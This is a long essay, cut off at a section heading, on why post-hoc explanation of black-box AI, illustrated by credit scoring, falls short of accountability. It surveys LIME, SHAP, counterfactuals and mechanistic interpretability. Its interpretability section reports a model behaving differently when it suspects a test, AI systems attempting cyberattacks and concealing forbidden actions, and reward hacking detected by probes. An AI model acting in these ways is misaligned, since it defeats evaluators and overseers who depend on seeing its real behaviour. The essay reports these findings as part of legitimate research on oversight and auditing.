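# Why explaining a black-box AI system is not enough for accountability, and what outside controls can add

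## What does accountability require, and what is explanation supposed to contribute?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets credit, a job or parole. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people can observe the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. A common remedy is to demand explanation or openness. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that transparency is among the principles AI ethics frameworks cite most often. Supporters hope that people who can see why a system produced a decision can also hold somebody responsible for it. Whether they are right depends on what accountability consists of and which part of it an explanation can supply.

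A woman applies for a loan. The lender feeds her income, debts and payment history into a neural network, which estimates the chance that she will fall behind on repayments. The estimate is above the lender's cut-off, so the lender refuses her. She wants to know why, and whether the refusal was fair. The lender is the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). It may also be the provider (the organisation that develops the system), or it may have bought the network from someone else.

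Real lenders work in much this way. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a network at the digital bank Nubank that supports credit decisions for over 100 million users. At its core, a transformer with 330 million parameters, the kind of network behind language models, processes customers' raw transactions. A second component handles 291 conventional features such as credit-bureau scores. The bank trained the combined network to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months ahead. Its older method relied on hand-made summaries of the transactions, and Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are "relatively interpretable". The new network ranked risky customers 1.25 per cent better on a standard measure, about three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade. The bank Revolut reports in *PRAGMA*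 (2026) that enlarging its models from 10 million to 1 billion parameters brought large gains on credit scoring. So at least these two banks have a commercial incentive to use models that are harder to interpret.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation, written as f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers describing the applicant, θ (theta) stands for the parameters, and f is the fixed procedure for combining the two. The calculation runs in layers, each taking the previous layer's results as its input, so a three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights and constants together make up θ.

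Training sets the values of the network's parameters. The developers start from small random numbers, run the records of past customers through the network, and use a cost function to measure how far the outputs are from what those customers did. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats this many times. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, points out that the training examples specify only what the last layer must produce. The algorithm determines what the layers in between do, so nobody at the lender wrote down the rule the network uses to score applicants.

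A toy example from another textbook chapter, *Feedforward Neural Networks*, shows what this does to readability. The task is to learn the rule "if a then b, else c". It could stand for a simple lending policy: if the applicant is already a customer (a), go by her record with the lender (b), otherwise go by her credit-bureau file (c), with 1 for yes or good and 0 for no or bad. One training run produced this network, in which S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

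h₁ = max(0, 2.47a + 0.0000236b − 2.74c + 2.74)

h₂ = max(0, 3.62a + 4.01b + 0.228c − 3.84)

score = S(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The model follows the rule to within 1 per cent. For a new applicant with no record at the lender and a good bureau file (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1), h₁ and h₂ are both zero, so her score of 0.99 comes entirely from the constant 4.95. If her file is bad instead, h₁ rises to 2.74 and the score drops below 0.001. But nobody could tell from the number 4.95 alone that it represents a good credit file, and a second training run could well give quite different numbers for the same rule.

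That network has eleven parameters, while Nubank's transformer has about thirty million times as many. If the lender published all the parameters, the refused applicant could in principle recompute her score exactly, but she still would not know whether it depended on her income, a mistake in her file, or her postcode.

### Interpretability, explanation, transparency, auditability

Interpretability and post-hoc explanation are different responses to the problem of black-box AI. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works inside. A lender can get it by choosing a model simple enough to follow, such as a short table of points. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied afterward to a model that nobody can follow. The method often uses a simpler model that imitates the original near the case in question. The explanation might tell the applicant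 that two missed payments weighed most. That statement can be clear and still be wrong about the original model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what actually produced the score.

Transparency means disclosing who built the system, what data they used, how they tested it, and who oversees it. Mittelstadt distinguishes black-box models whose internals outsiders can't access from those whose internals are known but too complex to understand. Disclosure solves only the lack of access. For example, Lechterman (2021) recounts in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that Reddit once published code showing how it moderates content, and leading computer scientists disagreed about what the code meant.

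A system is auditable if it can be independently assessed against a stated standard. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, as long as an auditor has documents, logs and traceable data to work from. But they also list the opacity of complex models among the main barriers to auditing, so auditability is less separate from transparency and explainability in practice than it is by definition.

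### Accountability as a relation

Accountability means something different from any of these words. Most AI researchers borrow their definition from public administration, where Bovens set it out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union. *Follow the Norm* (2026) is a recent example of applying this definition to AI. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament or a single journalist.

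In the loan case the actor is the lender, perhaps together with the provider, and not the network. Lechterman reports a contrary view from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders, that an AI system can be accountable in a thin sense because people can modify or delete it. Even if so, deleting the network does not help the refused applicant. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, includes bank lending among his examples. In his account the forum questions a responsible party, in the hope that judgement and sanctions lead to better versions of the system.

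The applicant's place is less settled. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, and says courts often arbitrate. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) would instead give people who have been harmed, or their representatives, a place in the forum. On either account, she will probably need a regulator or a court to back her, because a lender can ignore a letter from an applicant.

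For an accountability relation to work, according to the political scientist Olsen, someone has to establish the facts, assign responsibility, apply a standard, and be able to impose sanctions. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge study of democratic accountability quotes this list.

Explanation is supposed to help establish the facts of the refusal, which include the data the lender used, the version of the network, the score and the cut-off. The forum must also be able to question what the lender tells it. The *Introduction* adds that this takes time and expertise, which many forums lack.

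A standard is a different kind of thing from a fact, and no amount of information about the network contains one. Lechterman imagines a credit-rating algorithm that widens access to credit, curbs capricious loan officers and lowers default rates, yet treats certain people unfairly. Whether it passes depends on how much weight one gives to intentions, actions or results. Accountability can check conduct against a standard once there is one, but it cannot say what the standard should be. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a related complaint about methods that name the most influential inputs: a list of inputs does not show whether the reasoning was defensible under any explicit norm, or who answers for it. (The remedy proposed there is a different architecture with inspectable reasoning built in.)

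Determining who should answer for an AI system's decision is hard for reasons that have little to do with opacity. Cooper and colleagues return to four barriers that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, and even a perfect explanation of the applicant's score would not remove any of them. Many people contribute to a system, so no one person bears much of the blame; developers treat bugs as unavoidable; organisations blame the computer; and owners disclaim liability in their terms of service.

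Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never imposes one, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Kun agrees that without a sanction there is no accountability. Bovens prefers the milder word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally sanction anyone but still often secure redress. He also acknowledges scholars who consider reporting, justifying and debating enough. On their view explanation contributes more to accountability, though it still has to reach a forum that can argue back. For that reason Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability. A lender that posts θ on its website has informed everyone but does not have to answer to any particular body.

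### Trust and trustworthiness

Explanations are also supposed to earn trust, such as a loan officer's willingness to rely on the score. That trust is justified when it matches how trustworthy the network and the lender are, which depends on whether the scores are accurate and the lender uses them properly. Often the two do not match. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) mentions car accidents caused by drivers who relied on incorrect GPS directions. It also cites research suggesting that access to an explanation can lower observers' trust in some decisions. Mittelstadt lists as one possible danger that someone could exploit users' trust with deceptive or false explanations. A fluent explanation of her refusal might satisfy the applicant even if the lender had scored her on another person's file. A rise in trust after an explanation is therefore weak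 evidence that the system is trustworthy.

### Three tools compared

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, generally favor explanation and set a modest standard for it. They say an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output. It should do this by showing at least one of the following: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. An investigator doesn't need to read the model's parameters, θ, to find this out. To see whether race affected a refusal, for example, the investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed and compare the results. The group concludes that, for now, the law can hold AI systems to roughly the same standard of explanation as human decision-makers.

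However, Doshi-Velez and colleagues say this works only if the lender has stored the data behind each decision and somebody has listed the relevant factors in advance. For example, nobody can find proxies for age (variables that stand in for it) in a data set that never recorded age. They also present two other tools alongside explanation: statistical evidence about a system's overall performance, and theoretical guarantees (proofs that a system has a certain property).

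| Tool | What it could show about the lender | Where it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Which factors weighed most in this refusal | Aims that nobody can fully specify; inputs that may be wrong | Factors that nobody listed or recorded beforehand |
| Statistical evidence | Whether men get more loans than women, other factors being equal | Outcomes that people can define and measure, if society can wait for some bad ones | Blame for a particular decision; aims that nobody can formalise in advance |
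| Theoretical guarantee | That the software applies the same cut-off to every score | Problems and solutions that people can state completely in formal terms, as in encryption | Most real settings |

The tools do not substitute for one another very well. Some discrimination shows up only in aggregate, so a regulator could read a thousand individually plausible explanations and miss it. An applicant cannot learn from an approval rate whether the lender confused her with somebody else. Requiring explanations may also lead a lender to use a less accurate model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think society may accept a slightly less accurate loan system in return for being able to verify that it does not discriminate.

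### Necessary, sufficient, or merely useful

Cooper and colleagues report that proponents of Bovens's framework regard transparency and explainability as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) reaches a similar position for medicine, calling explainability "only a tool". Explanation does not seem necessary in every case, however. Under strict liability, for example, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whatever its reasons were. But where the law permits some reasons for refusing a loan and forbids others, it is hard to see how a forum could judge a single refusal without some account of the reasons. It is more defensible to say that explanation may help, and may sometimes be necessary, but is not sufficient.

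If accountability includes a forum and possible consequences, then by definition an explanation cannot amount to it, and defenders of interpretability can concede this without weakening their position. The harder question is whether a good explanation would give a court all the facts it needs when the lender is easy to identify, the law is settled and the court is ready to act. If it would, the sensible course is to work on better explanations. It may not, because the lender picks which explanation to offer, the network fails on unusual inputs, the bias lies in the data, or the network has changed since the refusal. The court would then need something more, and the candidates are outside controls, which are checks that do not depend on understanding the model's internals: testing, guarantees, forensic audit, liability and inspection.

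## Can an explanation be relied on when the parties' interests conflict?

If the refused applicant asks the lender for its reasons, nobody can find them by inspecting the network's parameters, so the lender runs a post-hoc explanation method and sends her the result. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation, can produce three different explanations of the same refusal.

### Three accounts of one refusal

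LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out the steps. The lender invents a number of applicants who differ slightly from the real one, say with a little more income or a little less debt, and runs each of them through the network f. Each invented applicant zᵢ gets a weight πᵢ = exp(−distance²/σ²), so the ones most like her count most, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The lender then looks for the coefficients w that minimise

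Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

The first term measures how badly the simple formula w·z reproduces the network's scores. The second is the total size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero and keeps the explanation short. The lender reports the few largest coefficients. If the coefficient for debt is the largest, the applicant learns that debt mattered most for people very similar to her.

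SHAP instead divides up the gap between her score and an average score. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players, and treats the features as the players. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the share of feature j, out of d features, as

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

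Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out j. The value v(S) is the network's average output when the lender fixes the features in S at the applicant's values and draws the rest from a reference dataset, such as its past customers. So the second bracket is the change in the average when the lender fixes j as well. The fraction in front averages that change over all the orders in which the lender could fix the features one at a time.

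Take a network with only two features, income and debt, and some invented numbers:

| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income | 22% |
| Debt | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

If the lender fixes income first, the risk goes up by 12 points (from 10 to 22). If it fixes income after debt, the risk goes up by 24 points (from 16 to 40). Income's SHAP value is the average of the two, 18. For debt the two steps are 6 and 18, so its SHAP value is 12. The two SHAP values add up to 30 points, the gap between her 40 per cent and the average of 10. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets of features. For the 291 conventional features in Nubank's credit model, that number has 88 digits, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

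A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, for example "you would have got the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher". Formally, the lender looks for the smallest change u for which x + u gets a different decision from the original application x. Günther and colleagues point out that practical software only searches for a nearby point with a different outcome, and may miss a nearer one.

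### What the lender wants from an explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the value of post-hoc explanations depends on who is using them and why. A developer who is debugging a network wants to know what it really does, since a wrong explanation only wastes her time. But a lender facing a complaint has an incentive to offer an explanation that nobody can contest, because the applicant may use it to argue that the refusal was discriminatory. The lender can do this without lying because, according to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated black-box function has no single true reason for its output, which leaves many plausible ones to choose from.

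Bordt and colleagues support this with experiments on small public datasets. One uses 1994 US census data and a model, built from many decision trees, that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They applied four methods to the same person and model: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and one based on counterfactuals. The attributions differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave age a large share, while the counterfactual method ranked capital gains highest. A defender of these methods could reply that they measure different things and so should differ. Bordt and colleagues accept this and say it is their point, because the lender decides what to measure.

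Even a single explanation method can produce many explanations for the same person. On the German Credit dataset, which describes borrowers by 20 features, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. A lender could choose one about credit history and leave out one about a personal characteristic.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. On data about diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest (another collection of decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data twice, first with the real diagnoses and then with random labels. Its accuracy was 96 per cent with the real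 diagnoses and 36 per cent with the random labels, but the SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. A plausible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

SHAP also depends on the reference dataset. In the two-feature example, income contributed 18 points and debt 12. The lender could instead compare the applicant only with people who earn what she earns and whose debts vary as much as everyone else's. Fixing her income would then change nothing, so income would get 0 points and debt 18. The main reason for the refusal would switch from income to debt, even though the network and the applicant are the same and either comparison is defensible.

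Most of these demonstrations are pictures of individual cases, and none involves a real lender. They show that the lender has room to choose, but not how often the choice would change what an applicant or a court concludes. The lender has this room even if everybody follows the rules. Yadav and colleagues also cite several studies in which a dishonest provider could manipulate explanations.

### Testing the decisions instead

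A regulator who wants to check whether the lender's explanation has anything to do with the network must be able to submit applications and see the results. Bordt and colleagues argue that with this access she no longer needs the explanation, because she can create her own test applications and compare, say, the approval rates of men and women. If she also gets the source code and the training data, she can check that the lender ran its explanation method properly. She still can't show that the lender picked the "correct" explanation, because no such explanation exists.

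Bordt and colleagues object only to explanations that an interested party supplies. They admit that the regulator's own tests might resemble some explanation methods, but what matters to them is that the regulator, not the lender, designs the tests. For example, resubmitting an application with only the race changed counts as an explanation in the sense of Doshi-Velez and colleagues. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how much a regulator can learn from queries alone, and an ordinary applicant cannot query the network at all.

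Yadav and colleagues propose a partial remedy for the applicant. Before any applications come in, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that ties it to one set of parameters without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that lets the applicant verify that it used those parameters and the agreed version of LIME, but reveals nothing else about the network. For neural networks on three standard datasets, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The scheme would stop a lender from picking whichever explanation suits it after a complaint arrives. However, the lender could still choose a convenient method at the outset, and the proof shows only that LIME ran correctly, not that it describes the network well.

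### What attribution methods cannot do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot remove this ambiguity. The family includes every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the score and the average score, as 18 and 12 added up to 30. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

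Say the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would lower her estimated risk. She sees only the attribution for income and has to decide between "lower" and "higher". Her rule for deciding has a sensitivity (the chance that it detects "lower" when that is the truth) and a specificity (the chance that it gives "higher" when that is the truth). Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case over all the models she might be facing, and prove that

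specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A fair coin toss does just as well. The theorem applies to any class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. If income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal her score minus the average, which is 40 − 10 = 30, whether the risk estimate rises or falls with income around her present salary. This attribution measures her difference from the average over other people, whose incomes may be far from hers, but she wanted to know how the estimate changes with income near her own.

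A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks in the usual way on eight public datasets, including one about credit approval. They used the attributions to guess whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients (the slope of the output at the point in question) sometimes did much better on tabular data like a lender's, but there was no way to know in advance when they would.

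They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. With ten features and a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change, roughly 20,000 queries are enough to catch, without false alarms, over 90 per cent of the cases in which a 5 per cent change in a feature moves the output by more than 1 per cent. This fits with what Bordt and colleagues say about regulators, that somebody who can query the network has a more reliable tool than SHAP.

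### Are there ways around the theorems?

Günther and colleagues, who include two of the authors of the Bordt paper, asked when an explanation tells its recipient anything new. Once the applicant knows her score, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one. The explanation should then let her rule out more. They call it informative if the models that remain are a less complex set than before, as measured by Rademacher complexity:

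Rₙ(F) = E [ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, so the formula measures how well the best model in the set F can match n random labels. If the applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree of some unknown depth, neither SHAP nor an ordinary counterfactual is informative, because a deep enough tree can agree with the explanation and still make almost any decision about other applicants.

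The lender could vouch that its model is simple, for instance that its trees never exceed a certain depth. Alternatively, it could give an explanation that holds for a whole region. The true nearest counterfactual does this, because it implies that nobody closer to the applicant than the counterfactual would have got the loan. Both options require the lender to make an additional claim about its model, which somebody then has to check. It is also unclear how much they would achieve, since the definition only covers whether there is any information, not whether there is enough to be useful.

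Günther and colleagues argue that because all these methods work by probing the network at points other than the applicant's, a good explanation should also be informative about those points. This seems a fair standard for a regulator, but it may be stricter than an applicant needs, since she may want only to understand her own refusal, not to reconstruct the network.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove another limit, for features that move together, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining the same model on the same data with a different random seed can reverse which of the two appears more important overall. If two equally good models rank the features in opposite orders, no ranking can accurately reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and place every feature above or below every other. Caraker and colleagues found unstable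 rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average the attributions, and report a tie where there is no clear winner, which brings the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. This gives the applicant a stable account of what models of this kind tend to rely on, but it may not describe the one model used to refuse her.

Similarly, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports that even exact SHAP values violate one reasonable stability requirement in general, and meet three others only under restrictive assumptions such as a smooth model. So the problem can be avoided, but each way of doing so requires a simpler model, a further guarantee from the lender, or a less specific answer.

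### Using a model that people can read

Post-hoc explanations are therefore most dependable for the models that least need explaining. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This explanation is accurate, but anyone could have read the weights directly.

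In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Günther and colleagues quote her description of post-hoc explanations as "misleading and often wrong". If the lender used a points table, the refused applicant could add up her own points, and the lender could not choose among different explanations.

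The main drawback of a readable model, if there is one, is lower accuracy, and a bank will not lightly give up a gain like Nubank's. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli argues that Rudin assumed organisations could still choose between a readable model and a black box, and that those which have built language models into their work no longer have that choice. This is a serious objection for a public office that uses a language model to read letters and case files, since a decision tree cannot replace one. It has less force in credit scoring, where lenders have long used readable models and could go on doing so.

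Bordt and colleagues expected a readable model to make it harder for the lender to game the explanation, but knew of no research on the question. The results of Caraker and colleagues suggest that the lender would still have some discretion. Their results include Lasso, a method for fitting linear models that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. When two features are correlated, Lasso can give all the weight to one and drop the other. The points table might then include income and leave out debt, or the reverse, and the two versions would be about equally good. The explanation would be true of the model, which is a real improvement, but the lender would still have chosen the model.

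### Explanations as something to act on

Another defence is that people can use explanations even if they are incomplete. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2017 as a way to help people understand, contest and alter decisions. A counterfactual has an advantage over LIME and SHAP for altering a decision, because a single query can show whether it is true. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that €10,000 more income would have been enough. If it then refuses an otherwise identical application with that income under the same model, she knows the statement was false.

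A true counterfactual may still be of little use to a loan applicant. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that the nearest counterfactual may not correspond to any step a person can take. A lender with a hundred true counterfactuals can also send the applicant the one least likely to cause the lender trouble.

Contesting a decision is harder. Leonelli argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model, made by a different system with a different logic. The lender could concede that the explanation was poor and uphold the refusal. This argument seems right if the complaint is about how the network weighs its inputs, but less convincing if it is about the data. If the lender's letter mentions two missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, she has good grounds to object, whether or not those payments weighed most in the decision.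 Knowing which data the lender used would help her, but the lender could tell her that without any explanation method.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A loan officer may also see the score and the explanation before the lender decides. The officer's and the lender's interests mostly align, since both want to avoid mistakes. The explanation is meant to alert the officer when the score is wrong.

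In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who carried out 3,735 case reviews. Some cases were real financial transactions, and others came from public datasets, two of them about credit. Participants saw a model's score, sometimes alone and sometimes with an explanation from one of eight variants of SHAP. None of the variants reliably made participants more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. The usual technical measures of a good explanation, including faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or convincing. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, so they had little commercial reason to want this result. They warn of automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's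 output, but they infer it from the gap between confidence and accuracy and did not directly measure how often an explanation led someone to accept a wrong score.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more direct measurement. In this experiment, the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations.

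| | Advice alone | Separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Relied on the advice appropriately, overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw more followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and got no better at telling which it was. Their overall result improved only because the advice was usually right. If they had behaved the same way with advice that was right less than about 47 per cent of the time, the richer display would have made their results worse. A credit model can be good on average and still be that inaccurate for an unusual group of applicants, who most need an officer to notice its errors. The experiment can't show how much of the effect is due to the explanations, because the people who saw more also saw the separate advice. With explanations alone, the overall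 figure was 63.9 per cent.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites studies in which people followed a mistaken AI, especially when the explanations were too complex or did not make the uncertainty clear. It also cites a study in which causal explanations helped people notice that the AI was unreliable, and people questioned the output more when a picture and a text gave conflicting explanations. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a study in which highlighting only the parts of an explanation that matched a person's own reasoning reduced over-reliance. The design of an explanation can therefore affect how much people rely on a mistaken AI, so a lender would have to test its own display on cases where the score is known to be wrong.

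## How much of a large model can researchers read, and would a complete reading be enough?

LIME and SHAP work only from a network's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers inside the network and tries to work out what they represent and how they produce the output. If this could be done for the lender's network, the lender could no longer pick from a hundred plausible explanations, because the calculation itself would be explained. The work requires white-box access, meaning permission to inspect the network's parameters and internal activity. The lender has this access, but the refused applicant does not. Most of the research concerns large language models, but Nubank's credit model uses the same kind of network, and a public office may use a language model to read case files.

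### What the tools read

Researchers start with the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Even in the toy lending network, the activations h₁ and h₂ are hard to read. The value of h₁ is 2.74 for a new applicant with a bad credit file and 2.47 for an existing customer with a good one, so a value in that range does not stand for any one fact about a person.

Language models have the same problem on a far larger scale. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) says researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, could make sense of some individual units, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

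**Probes.** A probe is the simplest tool for finding a concept in this mixture. Researchers collect examples with known answers, say a thousand texts about fictional scenarios and a thousand about real ones, record the activations h for each, and fit a formula such as

p = S(w·h + b)

Here S is the squeezing function from the toy network, and p is the estimated probability that the text is fictional. Researchers check the formula on examples they held back. A cruder version subtracts one group's average activations from the other's, which gives a direction v that represents the difference between the groups.

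*LatentQA* points out that probes usually return only a number or a single word. They also find only what researchers look for, and may detect information that the network contains but does not use. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers add the vector v to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Changing the activations in this way is called steering.

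*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80 per cent of them it wrote that it suspected a test. When researchers steered its internal activity away from directions associated with tests, it mentioned tests less often, and with some of those directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios. Steering in random directions had neither effect. The steered model was still no worse than the previous model, which had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of scenarios, but an inspector who saw only the new model's ordinary behaviour would have recorded no misbehaviour.

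**Sparse autoencoders.** These need no labelled examples. A second network learns to rewrite h as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild h from the list. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the rebuilding error, and D holds one learned direction for each entry of z. The second term pushes entries of z to zero, as in LIME, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers call these entries features, which here means internal patterns rather than inputs such as income. In language models, they have found a feature for hedging and another for music genres that express discontent.

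Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, and there can be millions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses another language model to write the descriptions and then scores their quality. Researchers therefore need to check separately how well the list of features reproduces the activations and how well the descriptions fit the features. The list may also be incomplete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the researchers had found about 3 per cent.

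**Circuit tracing** produces a diagram of which features trigger which others as a model processes a prompt. In Amodei's example, a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Researchers can test a diagram by suppressing one feature and seeing whether the later steps change as predicted. A comparable diagram for the refused applicant might run from a late payment in March, through something like "unreliable payer", to a higher estimate of risk. SHAP cannot supply those intermediate steps. But in 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

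**Translation into text.** The newest tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of a language model. The first copy receives h and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and has to produce a reconstruction ĥ of the original numbers. Training rewards both for making the two match, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild h must have captured what h contained. The score is

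FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the description helped no more than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The researchers reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score does not show that every sentence in the description is true. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers have no independent knowledge of what an activation encodes, so they cannot check a description against it directly. Some statements are false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the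 researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. In another test, they changed a planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the edit into a steering direction, and got the new rhyme about half the time.

The tool therefore gives investigators useful leads. Its descriptions would have the same weakness as a LIME explanation if used as evidence in court, because a separate model generates them.

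### Why two leading teams changed their aim

For years, interpretability researchers aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's team dropped this as its main aim in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they would work directly on safety problems and judge their methods by measurable results. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), said that the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It first measured how well they reconstructed activations and learned little from those measurements. When the team then tried them on concrete tasks, he said, the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering were better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name. A court usually has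 a named concept in mind, such as an applicant's age, so the simpler tools may suit it better.

Anthropic's team made a similar change and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Another is a worry that models' outputs and written reasoning will become less informative as the models improve. Anthropic is already starting to base production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The start-up Goodfire has also built probes for live use, which detect when a model is earning a high score by cheating at its task (*Models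 know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026).

Not everybody accepts that full understanding is out of reach. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no units that people could interpret. He blames this on faults in the model's design and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. He believes people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters.

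If he is right, a lender might get a more readable network without giving up accuracy, which would remove the usual excuse for using a black box. But he presents this as a working hypothesis, and Henry notes that the evidence for very large models comes from "preliminary audits" and one hand-picked example. Knowing what most units respond to also wouldn't explain how thousands of them combined to produce one refusal.

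### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

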